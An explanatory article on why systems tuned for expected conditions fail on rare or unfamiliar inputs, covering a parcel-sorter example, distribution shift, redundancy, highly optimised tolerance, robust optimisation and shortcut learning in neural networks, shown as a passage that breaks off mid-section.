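# Brittleness of over-specialised systems on rare and unfamiliar inputs, and how far redundancy protects them

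## What brittleness, unfamiliar inputs and redundancy mean

Brittleness is a large loss of performance caused by a small or unfamiliar change. Engineers apply the word to power grids, control software and whole organisations, and machine-learning researchers apply it to trained models that score well on familiar data but badly on slightly different data. The standard engineering protection against failure is redundancy, which means having more components or resources than normal operation needs, so that one failure need not stop the whole system. Redundancy works well against parts wearing out, but its value against brittleness is less certain because a spare copy of a machine has the same weaknesses as the original.

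### The parcel sorter

A parcel sorter can illustrate most of the terms used here. It has a conveyor belt, a camera that finds and reads the address label, and a row of arms that push each parcel into the chute for its destination. Its designers choose the belt speed, the camera angle and the force of the arms to suit cardboard boxes, because nearly all the parcels are cardboard boxes.

Real postal services publish limits of this sort. The US Postal Service rule *Parcel Processing Categories Simplification* (Federal Register, 2024) limits a "machinable" parcel to 22 inches long, 18 wide and 15 high, and to 25 pounds, and requires room for the address, barcode and postage on a single flat surface. It excludes tubes, rolls, cans and wooden or metal boxes of any size. An older edition of the Service's mailing manual, USPS's *ARCHIVED DMM* (2007), also excluded parcels above the minimum size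 that did not slide on a smooth surface roughly as a fibreboard box does. Friction is easy to forget, and a sorter can depend on it even if no written rule mentions it.

Suppose a sorting centre has no such rule and feeds its machine whatever arrives. The input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, in training or in use. Here it might be 999 boxes for every poster tube. The tube is a rare input, one that is part of the expected distribution but seldom occurs. A bicycle wheel with a label tied to a spoke is an out-of-distribution input, of a kind that nobody built, tuned or trained the system to handle. If a poster shop opens next door and tubes rise to one parcel in twenty, the centre has a distribution shift, which means that the inputs in use differ from those that shaped the tuning. A strip of glossy tape across the label of an ordinary box is a perturbation, an accidental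 or deliberate change to an input or to operating conditions.

Engineers tune the belt and arms by hand. The label reader is more likely to be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running the network on many examples with known answers and adjusting the parameters, step by step, to lower the average error. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment. The systems that now answer questions and write code are built on such models.

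A trained model relies on its training examples instead of the designers' picture of a normal parcel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a road-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operational design domain, the range of conditions for which its developers must show that it is safe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. A less obvious gap arises when the developers choose the training settings that give the highest score, but the resulting model has failed to learn one particular sign.

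Hodge and colleagues count the rare European sign as out-of-distribution for the model, though inside the domain. It is still useful to distinguish rare inputs from unfamiliar ones, because a developer who knows that a sign is rare can photograph more of them, but can't plan to collect a kind of input that nobody foresaw.

According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers reserve "out-of-distribution" for entirely new classes of thing, while others also use it for familiar classes in new styles or contexts. Unfamiliar inputs can also be hard to distinguish from rare ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which presents a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift, points out that a setting may appear very rarely in the training data, making it neither properly new nor properly familiar. For language models, the training text is so vast that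 researchers struggle to define what it left out, according to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024).

### Odd parcels, altered parcels and a changed mix

People often confuse three separate problems: an unusual input, a small change to a usual input, and a change in how often each kind of input occurs. The tube that rolls off the belt is an unusual input, and every other parcel that day travels as before. Glossy tape on a box is a small change to a usual input, and a clerk would still read the label at a glance. The poster shop changes how often each kind of parcel arrives. The sorter has handled every kind before, but the centre's error rate rises because the kind the sorter handles worst has become common.

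A system that handles one of these problems well may not handle another. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) separates resistance to small perturbations from resistance to larger shifts in the data, and reports conflicting findings on whether the two aims conflict. Perturbations can be accidental, as with tape, dust or a loose camera mounting, but they can also be alterations that an attacker has searched for to fool a model. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that a model's resistance to crafted alterations is not necessarily a valid measure of its resistance to accidental ones.

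Changes in the mix have a simple mathematical form. Koh and colleagues treat data as a mixture of domains, meaning groups of similar inputs such as the tissue slides of one hospital or the satellite images of one region. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the distributions within each domain, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the domains' shares, the whole distribution is

P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …

Koh and colleagues call it a subpopulation shift when training has covered every domain and only the domains' shares change, as happens with the poster shop. They call it domain generalisation when none of the domains in use appeared in training, as when a hospital adopts a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' slides. Other researchers classify shifts differently. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) groups changes in the frequency of familiar classes with the appearance of classes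 the model has never seen.

A shift can also change the right answers while the parcels stay the same. If the post office redraws its delivery districts, the same labels belong in different chutes. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same but the probability of each answer given the input, p(y|x), changes. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. An engineer who hears only that a system is "out of distribution" therefore doesn't know which of these has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by trial and reward, where the starting conditions, the sensors, the environment's dynamics, the reward, or several of these may have changed.

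### Brittleness and ordinary error

Every parcel sorter makes mistakes. It misreads a smudged digit, or an arm fires a moment late, and one parcel in several thousand goes astray. Such ordinary errors are spread thinly across all parcels and increase gradually as conditions worsen. A brittle sorter fails abruptly when parcels pass a certain limit. For example, it handles 22-inch boxes almost perfectly but jams at the first bend on every 24-inch box.

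In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016), a systems engineer at Ohio State University, describes brittleness as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. He adds that the people responsible for a system tend to underestimate how brittle it is. He also denies that such events are simply a matter of low frequency. The tube is an example, since its rarity would do no harm if the designers had given the belt a cradle for tubes instead of assuming that parcels have flat sides.

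*Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) defines brittleness, by analogy with materials science, as hardness divided by ductility. Hardness is performance within tolerance, and ductility is performance outside it. In an invented example, a sorter that handles 10,000 parcels an hour within its limits and 500 beyond them has a brittleness of 20, while one that handles 8,000 and 4,000 has a brittleness of 2. By this measure, a machine can become more brittle without getting worse at anything. For example, a faster belt that speeds up only standard boxes would raise a sorter's brittleness.

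Robustness is the opposite of brittleness. NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international definition under which a system is robust if it keeps performing at the same level when circumstances vary. It defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, and asks developers to measure it on realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. This is sensible, but such test sets will contain few rare inputs and no unforeseen ones.

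### What an average can hide

Suppose the centre handles a million parcels, of which 999,000 are boxes and 1,000 are tubes. Sorter A sends every box to the right chute and every tube to the wrong one. Sorter B makes one mistake in a thousand on both boxes and tubes, so it missorts 999 boxes and one tube. Both have an average accuracy of 99.9%.

| | Sorter A | Sorter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on boxes | 100% | 99.9% |
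| Accuracy on tubes | 0% | 99.9% |
| Average, tubes 0.1% of parcels | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Average, tubes 5% of parcels | 95% | 99.9% |

Average accuracy is the accuracy on each kind of parcel, weighted by that kind's share of all parcels. A kind that makes up 0.1% of parcels can therefore change the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the machine sorts every one of them wrongly. A small trial may miss the fault altogether, because a random sample of 1,000 parcels has about a 37% chance of containing no tubes. The fault in Sorter A shows up in the average only after the poster shop has opened.

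Trained models can have the same problem. Developers usually train them for average performance, and the models can then underperform on important subclasses, as *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) notes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) named unrecognised subsets of cases within a dataset "hidden stratification" and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

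Newer models show the same pattern. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested three models that sort cells into types on three datasets, where the imbalance between cell types reached as high as 2,822 to one. Under ordinary training, overall accuracy exceeded recall on the rare types (the share of them that the model identified) in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper attributes the gap to the imbalance in the data. But giving rare types more weight in training also helped, so the training objective is partly responsible too.

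*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested eight small open language models on diagnosing rare diseases. Their first guess was right in about 40% of cases for the less rare diseases, but in 5% or fewer for the ultra-rare ones. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 18.6% on the ultra-rare group, so scale helps but does not close the gap. Averaging by disease instead of by case shrinks the small models' drop to between twofold and sixfold. Ultra-rare diseases may also be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to training data, so rarity need not explain the whole drop.

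The obvious remedy is to report results by group. For a model that classifies land use from satellite images, Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and they judge the model by its worst region. Public leaderboards rarely publish such breakdowns, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). Even a good breakdown covers only the groups someone thought to name.

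### More than one of something

Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines redundancy as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". A note adds that the additional means can be intentionally different. A companion entry, *diverse redundancy* (2015), covers redundant functions that use different designs or resources to make common-cause failures less likely. In a common-cause failure, several redundant components fail from one cause, such as a power cut that stops every sorter in the building.

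Redundancy takes several forms. A standby backup stays inoperative until the main component fails, then takes over (IALA Dictionary, *Standby redundancy*). In majority voting, three or more components run at once, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the answer that most of them give. Spare capacity means having more belts, generators or servers than the normal load requires. A model ensemble combines the outputs of multiple trained models by averaging or voting.

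All of these kinds of redundancy are useful in the sorting centre, but most of them don't help with the tube. A standby sorter of the same make can take over when the first one's motor burns out, but the tube will roll off its belt too. The standby may not even start, because the first sorter's controls can't detect that it is sending tubes to the wrong chute. Three identical label readers may all return the same wrong postcode for the box with the glossy tape, and the voter then passes it on. Extra belts relieve a Christmas rush but don't help with tubes. The benefit of an ensemble is harder to judge. Its members have different parameters, but if they all learned from the same photographs of boxes, they may still agree on the wrong answer.

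Identical copies protect against faults that affect one copy at a time, such as a worn bearing or a blown fuse. A design fault is present in every copy, so an input that triggers it in one will trigger it in the others. This happened in August 2023, when a single flight plan stopped both the main and backup computers of the UK's air traffic service.

Diversity means differences between redundant components that make them fail on different inputs. Building the components differently can produce diversity but doesn't guarantee it. Two parcel sorters from rival manufacturers may have no parts in common but still both depend on a flat label, so both would fail on a tube-shaped parcel. Engineers call it a coincident failure when two or more components fail on the same input, whatever the cause. A clerk sorting by hand relies on fewer of the same assumptions as the machine and could easily sort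 the tube, but at a few hundred parcels an hour would be too slow to replace the machine.

It is much harder to find out how many of the sorters in a building will fail on the same parcel than to count them, especially when no parcel of that kind has ever arrived. When does redundancy help with an input that none of the components was built to handle?

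## How optimising for expected conditions leaves a system exposed to others

Designers have limited material, time or money for protection. If they want good average performance, they devote most of it to the most common conditions and leave the rest for less common ones. This can make the system brittle, though designers rarely intend it. Between 1999 and 2002, Jean Carlson, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and John Doyle, a control theorist at Caltech, developed this observation into a mathematical theory they called highly optimised tolerance.

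### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a toy forest on a square grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell either holds a tree or stands empty. A single spark then lands somewhere on the grid. If it lands on an empty cell, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to the neighbouring trees, then to their neighbours, until it has burnt the whole connected patch. The yield Y is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

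Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the density, meaning the share of cells planted, and ⟨f⟩ is the average share burnt.

Suppose first that the forester plants at random. At low densities the patches of trees are small and separate, so extra trees raise the yield. Near a critical density, about 59% on a large grid, the patches join into one that spans the forest. Beyond that point extra trees mostly make the fire larger, and the yield falls towards zero as the grid fills.

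The forester can do much better by choosing where to leave the gaps, given a map of how likely a spark is in each cell. On Carlson and Doyle's map, sparks are most common in the upper left corner and extremely rare near the opposite one. One of their methods starts with a fully planted grid and clears straight lines across it, choosing their number and positions to give the highest yield. Another starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. Both methods produce compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, with smaller patches where sparks are more common, because a firebreak takes up the same room anywhere but saves more trees where there are more fires. The tree-by-tree method reaches yields above 0.9, meaning that, on average, more than 90% of the grid still holds trees after a spark.

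Now suppose sparks become equally likely everywhere. The chance of a spark hitting a patch is then proportional to the patch's area, so most fires start in the large patches the forester left undivided. Carlson and Doyle calculate that large fires become more frequent than small ones, the reverse of what the forester planned for.

A gap in a firebreak has a similar effect even if the sparks don't change. If one stray tree connects a patch of 50 trees to a patch of 300, a spark in the small patch destroys 351 trees instead of 50.

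In a randomly planted forest, unlike a tuned one, average losses don't depend on where the sparks fall, and adding or removing a few trees hardly matters. But random planting isn't safer. At 90% density, almost all the trees in a random forest belong to one patch, so most sparks burn nearly everything. A tuned forest with firebreaks in the wrong places can hardly do worse. The tuned forest is brittle because its yield drops so far from its own earlier level.

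Carlson and Doyle say that their model is "at best remotely connected with forest management", but they see the same combination of strengths and weaknesses in real systems. The internet copes well with the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software. Power grids withstand most disturbances, but a minor fault occasionally causes a huge blackout.

### Dividing a fixed budget

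The geometry of the forest isn't essential. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a version with only probabilities, losses and resources. Hazard i occurs with probability pᵢ. The designer spends an amount rᵢ on protection against it, and it causes a loss lᵢ when it strikes. In the simplest case lᵢ = 1/rᵢ, so doubling the protection halves the loss. With a total budget R, the designer's problem is to

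minimise L = Σ pᵢ/rᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢ = R.

Spending slightly more on hazard i reduces the expected loss at the rate pᵢ/rᵢ². If this rate were higher for one hazard than for another, the designer could reduce the total by moving some of the budget across. At the optimum the rate must therefore be the same for every hazard:

pᵢ/rᵢ² = λ, so rᵢ = √(pᵢ/λ).

The budget fixes the constant λ, which gives

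rᵢ = R √pᵢ / Σⱼ √pⱼ and L = (Σⱼ √pⱼ)² / R.

The protection against each hazard, rᵢ, is thus proportional to the square root of the hazard's probability, pᵢ. Manning and colleagues derive a more general rule, in which rᵢ is proportional to pᵢ raised to the power 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of dimensions of the thing to protect. A line has d = 1, which gives the square root.

Take two hazards with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and a budget of 1. The square roots are 0.995 and 0.1, so the common hazard gets 0.909 of the budget and the rare one 0.091. The common hazard then costs 1.10 when it strikes and the rare one costs 10.95. The expected loss is

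0.99 × 1.10 + 0.01 × 10.95 ≈ 1.20.

An even split loses 2.00 whichever hazard strikes, so tuning cuts the expected loss by 40%. If the frequencies of the two hazards swap, the tuned design's expected loss rises to 0.01 × 1.10 + 0.99 × 10.95, or about 10.85, while the even split's stays at 2.00.

The swap is an extreme case. The tuned design remains better than the even split until the rare hazard's share passes 9.1%, about nine times what the designer expected, so it is still the better choice even if the estimate is fairly bad. This is partly because the square root gives the rare hazard far more than 1% of the spending. A designer who matched spending to frequency, with 0.99 on one hazard and 0.01 on the other, would have an expected loss of 2.00, the same as the even split, and would lose 100 whenever the rare hazard struck.

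If the designer assigns a hazard a probability of zero, or never lists it, the formula gives it no protection. The loss 1/r is then infinite, which in practice means a total loss. Software engineers make a similar choice when they leave a calculation unprotected because they believe its input can't get too large, as the developers of the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software did.

### Large failures without a designer

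Under the square-root rule, a hazard 100 times rarer than another does ten times as much damage, so the theory predicts occasional very large losses. Self-organised criticality is a rival explanation for such losses that involves no optimisation. In this account, a system's own dynamics carry it to a critical point, like the density at which random patches of trees join up, where a small trigger can set off an avalanche of almost any size.

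Both theories can produce a power law, in which the probability of an event of size l or more falls in proportion to l^−α, so finding one in the records of fires or blackouts doesn't show which theory is right. The value of α doesn't show this either. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive α = 1.5 for a tuned forest in two dimensions and point out that the measured value for real forest fires is about 0.5. The budget version analysed by Manning and colleagues gives 0.5. But a well-known forest-fire model from the study of self-organised criticality also reproduces some properties of real wildfires, according to *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*.

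Carlson and Doyle propose a more direct check. If slightly rearranging a system's parts or changing its surroundings radically alters its behaviour, the system is probably tuned.

### Tuning on recent experience

The forester had an accurate map of the sparks, but a system that learns from experience can adapt only to the sparks that have landed so far. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated this difference in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*. They started with 1,000 small random forests, which competed for space, reproduced and mutated. Half were "tortoises", whose fitness was their average yield over every possible spark. The other half were "hares", whose fitness in each generation was their yield after one random spark. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died unless it was among the 50 fittest of its type.

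For long periods no spark landed in the low-risk corner of the grid. Firebreaks there took up room and protected nothing, so the hares that lacked them did best. The hares became denser than the tortoises and took nearly all the available places. When a spark eventually landed there, the hares fell back to their protected 50. The tortoises survived because they had kept a barrier near the corner. Their numbers doubled with each generation until the space was full, and then the hares began to crowd them out again.

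Without the protected places, one type took over within about ten generations, mainly by luck. When the tortoises won, they lasted indefinitely. The hares adapted faster and reached higher densities when they won, but a rare spark eventually killed them all.

The hares and tortoises faced the same sparks at the same frequencies, so the hares could collapse without any change in the environment, after a quiet period long enough for selection to remove their protection. Neural networks also adjust to a finite set of examples, though their training differs from this simulation in many ways.

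Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant with several habitats. In habitats where sparks were equally likely everywhere, the forests evolved a regular grid of firebreaks. In habitats where sparks clustered, these generalists were safe but did less well than the local specialists. Whenever a rare spark wiped out the specialists, the generalists moved in and gradually evolved into specialists themselves.

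### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Doyle had found a related weakness two decades earlier in control engineering. A controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. One standard design, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, minimises the average penalty for deviations and control effort in a linear system subject to random noise. It includes a Kalman filter, which estimates the system's condition from noisy measurements.

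The stability margin is how far the real system can depart from the designer's model before the controls make it unstable. By 1977 engineers knew that the linear-quadratic regulator always had a margin of 6 decibels in gain, a factor of two. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator adds a Kalman filter to this design, and engineers didn't yet know what margin it guaranteed. Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margin.

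His proof is a small counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let m be the real strength of the input relative to the strength that the design assumes, so that m = 1 means a perfect match. Let q be the weight that the designer puts on deviations, and σ the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the system can be stable only if

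1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(df).

If q and σ are both 1, an input 6% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of about 0.01% is enough. A second condition sets a lower limit on m, and this limit also approaches 1 as q and σ grow. Each of these controllers is optimal for the problem the designer stated. Doyle adds that engineers had often made the adjustments that shrink the margin, believing they improved the design's sensitivity.

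Doyle's counterexample proves only that optimality doesn't guarantee a stability margin. Many LQG controllers have good margins, and Doyle advised testing each design. He also suggested deliberately making the filter slightly worse than optimal by designing it for noise that isn't there.

### Optimal plans that break their own constraints

A linear programme finds the quantities, such as the output of each factory, that minimise a linear cost while satisfying a list of linear constraints. An optimal solution normally leaves no slack in several of the constraints, because any slack would be a chance to save money. A small error in the data can therefore make the solution violate a constraint, though the size of the violation is harder to guess.

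In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how optimal solutions to 90 problems from NETLIB, a library of linear programmes, hold up when the data change slightly. They treated simple coefficients such as 1 as exact, but randomly altered untidy ones such as 8.598819, which probably came from measurements, by up to 0.01%. Their later survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), reports that in 13 of the 90 problems the original optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its required value.

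In one problem, PILOT4, with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, the worst possible combination of 0.01% changes violated one constraint by 450%. That constraint requires a sum of positive and negative terms to reach about 23.4, so a 450% violation is a shortfall of about 105. Changes of 0.01% can only add up to 105 if the terms have a combined size of at least a million, which means the solution relied on very large terms cancelling almost perfectly.

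The other 77 problems stayed below the 50% threshold, though that threshold is lenient. Optimal solutions are therefore not always brittle, but a designer can't use the objective value alone to tell which ones are.

### What caution costs

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's remedy is robust optimisation. The designer replaces each uncertain number with a range of possible values, called an uncertainty set, and looks for the best solution that satisfies every constraint for every value in the set. On the NETLIB problems, protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times larger than those in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

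One of their engineering examples is a cantilever arm made of thin bars and designed to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. Under a different load only 1% as large, the arm gave 17 times as much as it did under the full design load. A robust version gave only 0.2% more than the optimal one under the design load, and hardly any more under the worst load in its uncertainty set.

The optimal design for an antenna made of 40 rings kept its response in unwanted directions down to 0.018, with the main beam close to 1. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated random errors of up to 0.1% in the strength of each ring, the unwanted response jumped to between 97 and 536. One robust design had a level of 0.065 without errors and stayed below 0.072 even with errors of 2%. Its error-free level is more than three times that of the optimal design, but no one could build the optimal antenna accurately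 enough to reach 0.018, so the robust design gives up much less performance in practice.

Newman and colleagues raise a different objection to the tuned forest. They argue that maximising average yield is a poor aim even if the spark map is right and the firebreaks have no gaps, because it accepts occasional disasters. They replace yield with a measure of utility,

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α,

where s is the share of the forest that burns. (This α is a measure of attitude to risk, unrelated to the exponent of a power law.) With α = 1 the forester cares only about the average. Lower values penalise large fires more heavily, and below zero the penalty for losing the whole forest becomes infinite.

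On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 for the ordinary optimum, 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5. By giving up between 0.4% and 1.8% of the yield, the forester makes large fires much rarer and rules out the loss of the entire forest. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss of yield could be greater in other models. They also conjecture, but didn't test, that a risk-averse design would hold up better if the sparks moved or firebreaks broke, because its largest patches are smaller.

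The two-hazard budget offers a simple check of the conjecture. Suppose the designer minimises the average squared loss, which counts one loss of 10 as heavily as a hundred losses of 1. Each hazard's protection is then proportional to the cube root of its probability, and the rare hazard gets 0.178 of the budget instead of 0.091. A designer could also keep minimising the average loss but allow a 10% chance that the two hazards' frequencies will swap. That raises the rare hazard's overall probability from 1% to 10.8%, and its share of the budget to 0.258.

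| How the designer splits the budget | Expected loss at 99:1 | Expected loss after a swap | Loss when the rare hazard strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 1.20 | 10.85 | 10.95 |
| Lowest average squared loss | 1.26 | 5.58 | 5.63 |
| Lowest average loss, allowing a 10% chance of a swap | 1.37 | 3.85 | 3.87 |
| Even split | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In this example the conjecture holds. Risk aversion lowers performance by 5% in expected conditions and nearly halves the loss after a swap. Designing for a possible swap lowers performance by about 15% and cuts the loss by nearly two thirds. The first steps away from the optimum reduce performance the least, as is usual near the top of a smooth curve.

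### Is optimisation itself to blame?

Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, describe the intricate structure of complex systems and their "robust yet fragile" behaviour as inevitably intertwined, rather than treating fragility as merely an accident of bad design. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, offer some mathematical support. They find that general measures of robustness and performance compete in networks with linear dynamics, so no design can maximise both.

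This trade-off is hard to avoid with a fixed budget, because whatever the designer spends on a rare hazard reduces the protection against a common one. But it can be very favourable, as it was for the cantilever arm and for most of the forest's large fires. Optimising doesn't have to produce a fragile design, since the even split is also an optimum: no other division of the budget has a lower worst-case loss. The extreme losses in these examples come from optimising an average, or a single assumed case, that gives little or no weight to the damaging conditions.

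These methods help with hazards that somebody has thought of, but much less with others. Squaring the losses makes no difference for a hazard that has been assigned a probability of zero. Splitting resources evenly between two hazards leaves none for a third, and robust optimisation guarantees nothing outside the uncertainty set. The antenna tolerated errors 20 times larger than its designers had allowed for, but they were errors of the same kind.

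Adding a special mechanism for each newly discovered hazard makes a system more complex. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue that complexity in advanced systems exists mainly to make them robust, but can itself create new fragility.

Carlson and Doyle mention a cruder approach, common in engineering, of accepting less than the maximum yield. A forester who plants fewer trees in smaller patches doesn't need to know where the next fire will start, because each fire can burn only one patch if the firebreaks hold.

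## Why trained models rely on patterns that fail outside their training data

In Carlson and Doyle's model, the forester knows where sparks are likely to land and chooses where to leave gaps between the trees. The developers of a neural network make few such choices, because training can settle on any pattern that lowers the average error, even one that holds only because of how someone collected the examples.

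### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. As an example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

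Three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also work on similar test pictures, so testing on those can't show which rule a network has learned. Nothing in the data favours the shape rule, although people assume it is the one the network is meant to learn.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because if farmers keep their cows on grass, a million photographs of cows will still mostly contain grass.

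### When the more accurate feature is the wrong one

Suppose a model can use two features to tell cows from camels. The animal's outline gives the right answer 90% of the time everywhere. The background gives the right answer 99% of the time in training, where nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. Then someone uses the model on photographs of cows on beaches and camels in green zoo enclosures, where the background is right only 10% of the time.

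| Feature | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 99% | 10% |

If a learner chooses the single feature that best predicts the animal in training, it will rely on the background. Its accuracy then falls from 99% in training to 10% outside the training data, far worse than chance, because the background there indicates the wrong animal nine times out of ten. If it had used the outline, its accuracy would have stayed at 90%.

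Using both features doesn't help. If their errors are independent and the two animals are equally common, the best rule for the training data weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The outline's weight is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2, and the background's is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The rule therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, which gives the same answers as using the background alone. Adding a second independent feature as accurate as the outline wouldn't change this, because the combined weight of about 4.4 would still be less than 4.6.

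Adding photographs from the new setting would help only if there were enough of them. If they make up a share s of the training data, the background's accuracy in training is 0.99 − 0.89s. This drops below 90% only when s passes 10.1%, so the learner still picks the background when one photograph in ten comes from the new setting.

Researchers study this problem with Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that a network with ordinary training classified only 57.3% of pictures correctly in its worst combination of bird and background. Kumar looked for the training pictures that break the background pattern by altering every picture in a fixed way and checking whether the trained network's answer changed. The answer seldom changed for pictures that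 fit the pattern, which share one rule, but changed far more often for the exceptions, which the network had fitted one by one. Giving these pictures more influence in training raised the worst result to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% possible when somebody has labelled every exception by hand.

A model can learn a shortcut even when the shortcut is no more accurate than the intended feature. According to research reviewed in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), neural networks are biased towards simple functions, and when several features are equally informative they tend to use the simplest. A model trained to recognise cows may therefore rely on the colour of the background, which is simpler than the outline of a cow.

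Removing shortcuts can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave two models that answer questions about pictures extra training on cases where a usual association gives the wrong answer. The models improved on such cases, including those with types of association left out of the extra training, but got worse on ordinary pictures. This fits the cow example, since the background is a useful clue when cows are on grass.

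### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the cow example the training data favour the background, so every learner should make the same mistake. But often the data don't favour any one rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on the usual test. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of training), then determine which model it produces.

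D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on photographs with severe artificial damage. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a collection of 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

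| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones, with correlations too weak to distinguish from zero. BiT lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50, but its copies also differed from one another.

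The same thing happened with networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random start of their last stage of training, yet their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference remained significant after D'Amour and colleagues accounted for the smaller sample.

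Copies of a model with different weaknesses can still make the same mistakes, which makes them less useful as backups for one another. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 50.9% of the photographs on average and the same answer for the other 49.1%. Their average accuracy was 25.9%, so both can have been right on at most about 25.9% of the photographs. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

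### Does accuracy carry over to shifted data?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too, even though shortcuts and underspecification suggest that the first reveals little about the second. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested each one on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a shifted distribution, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

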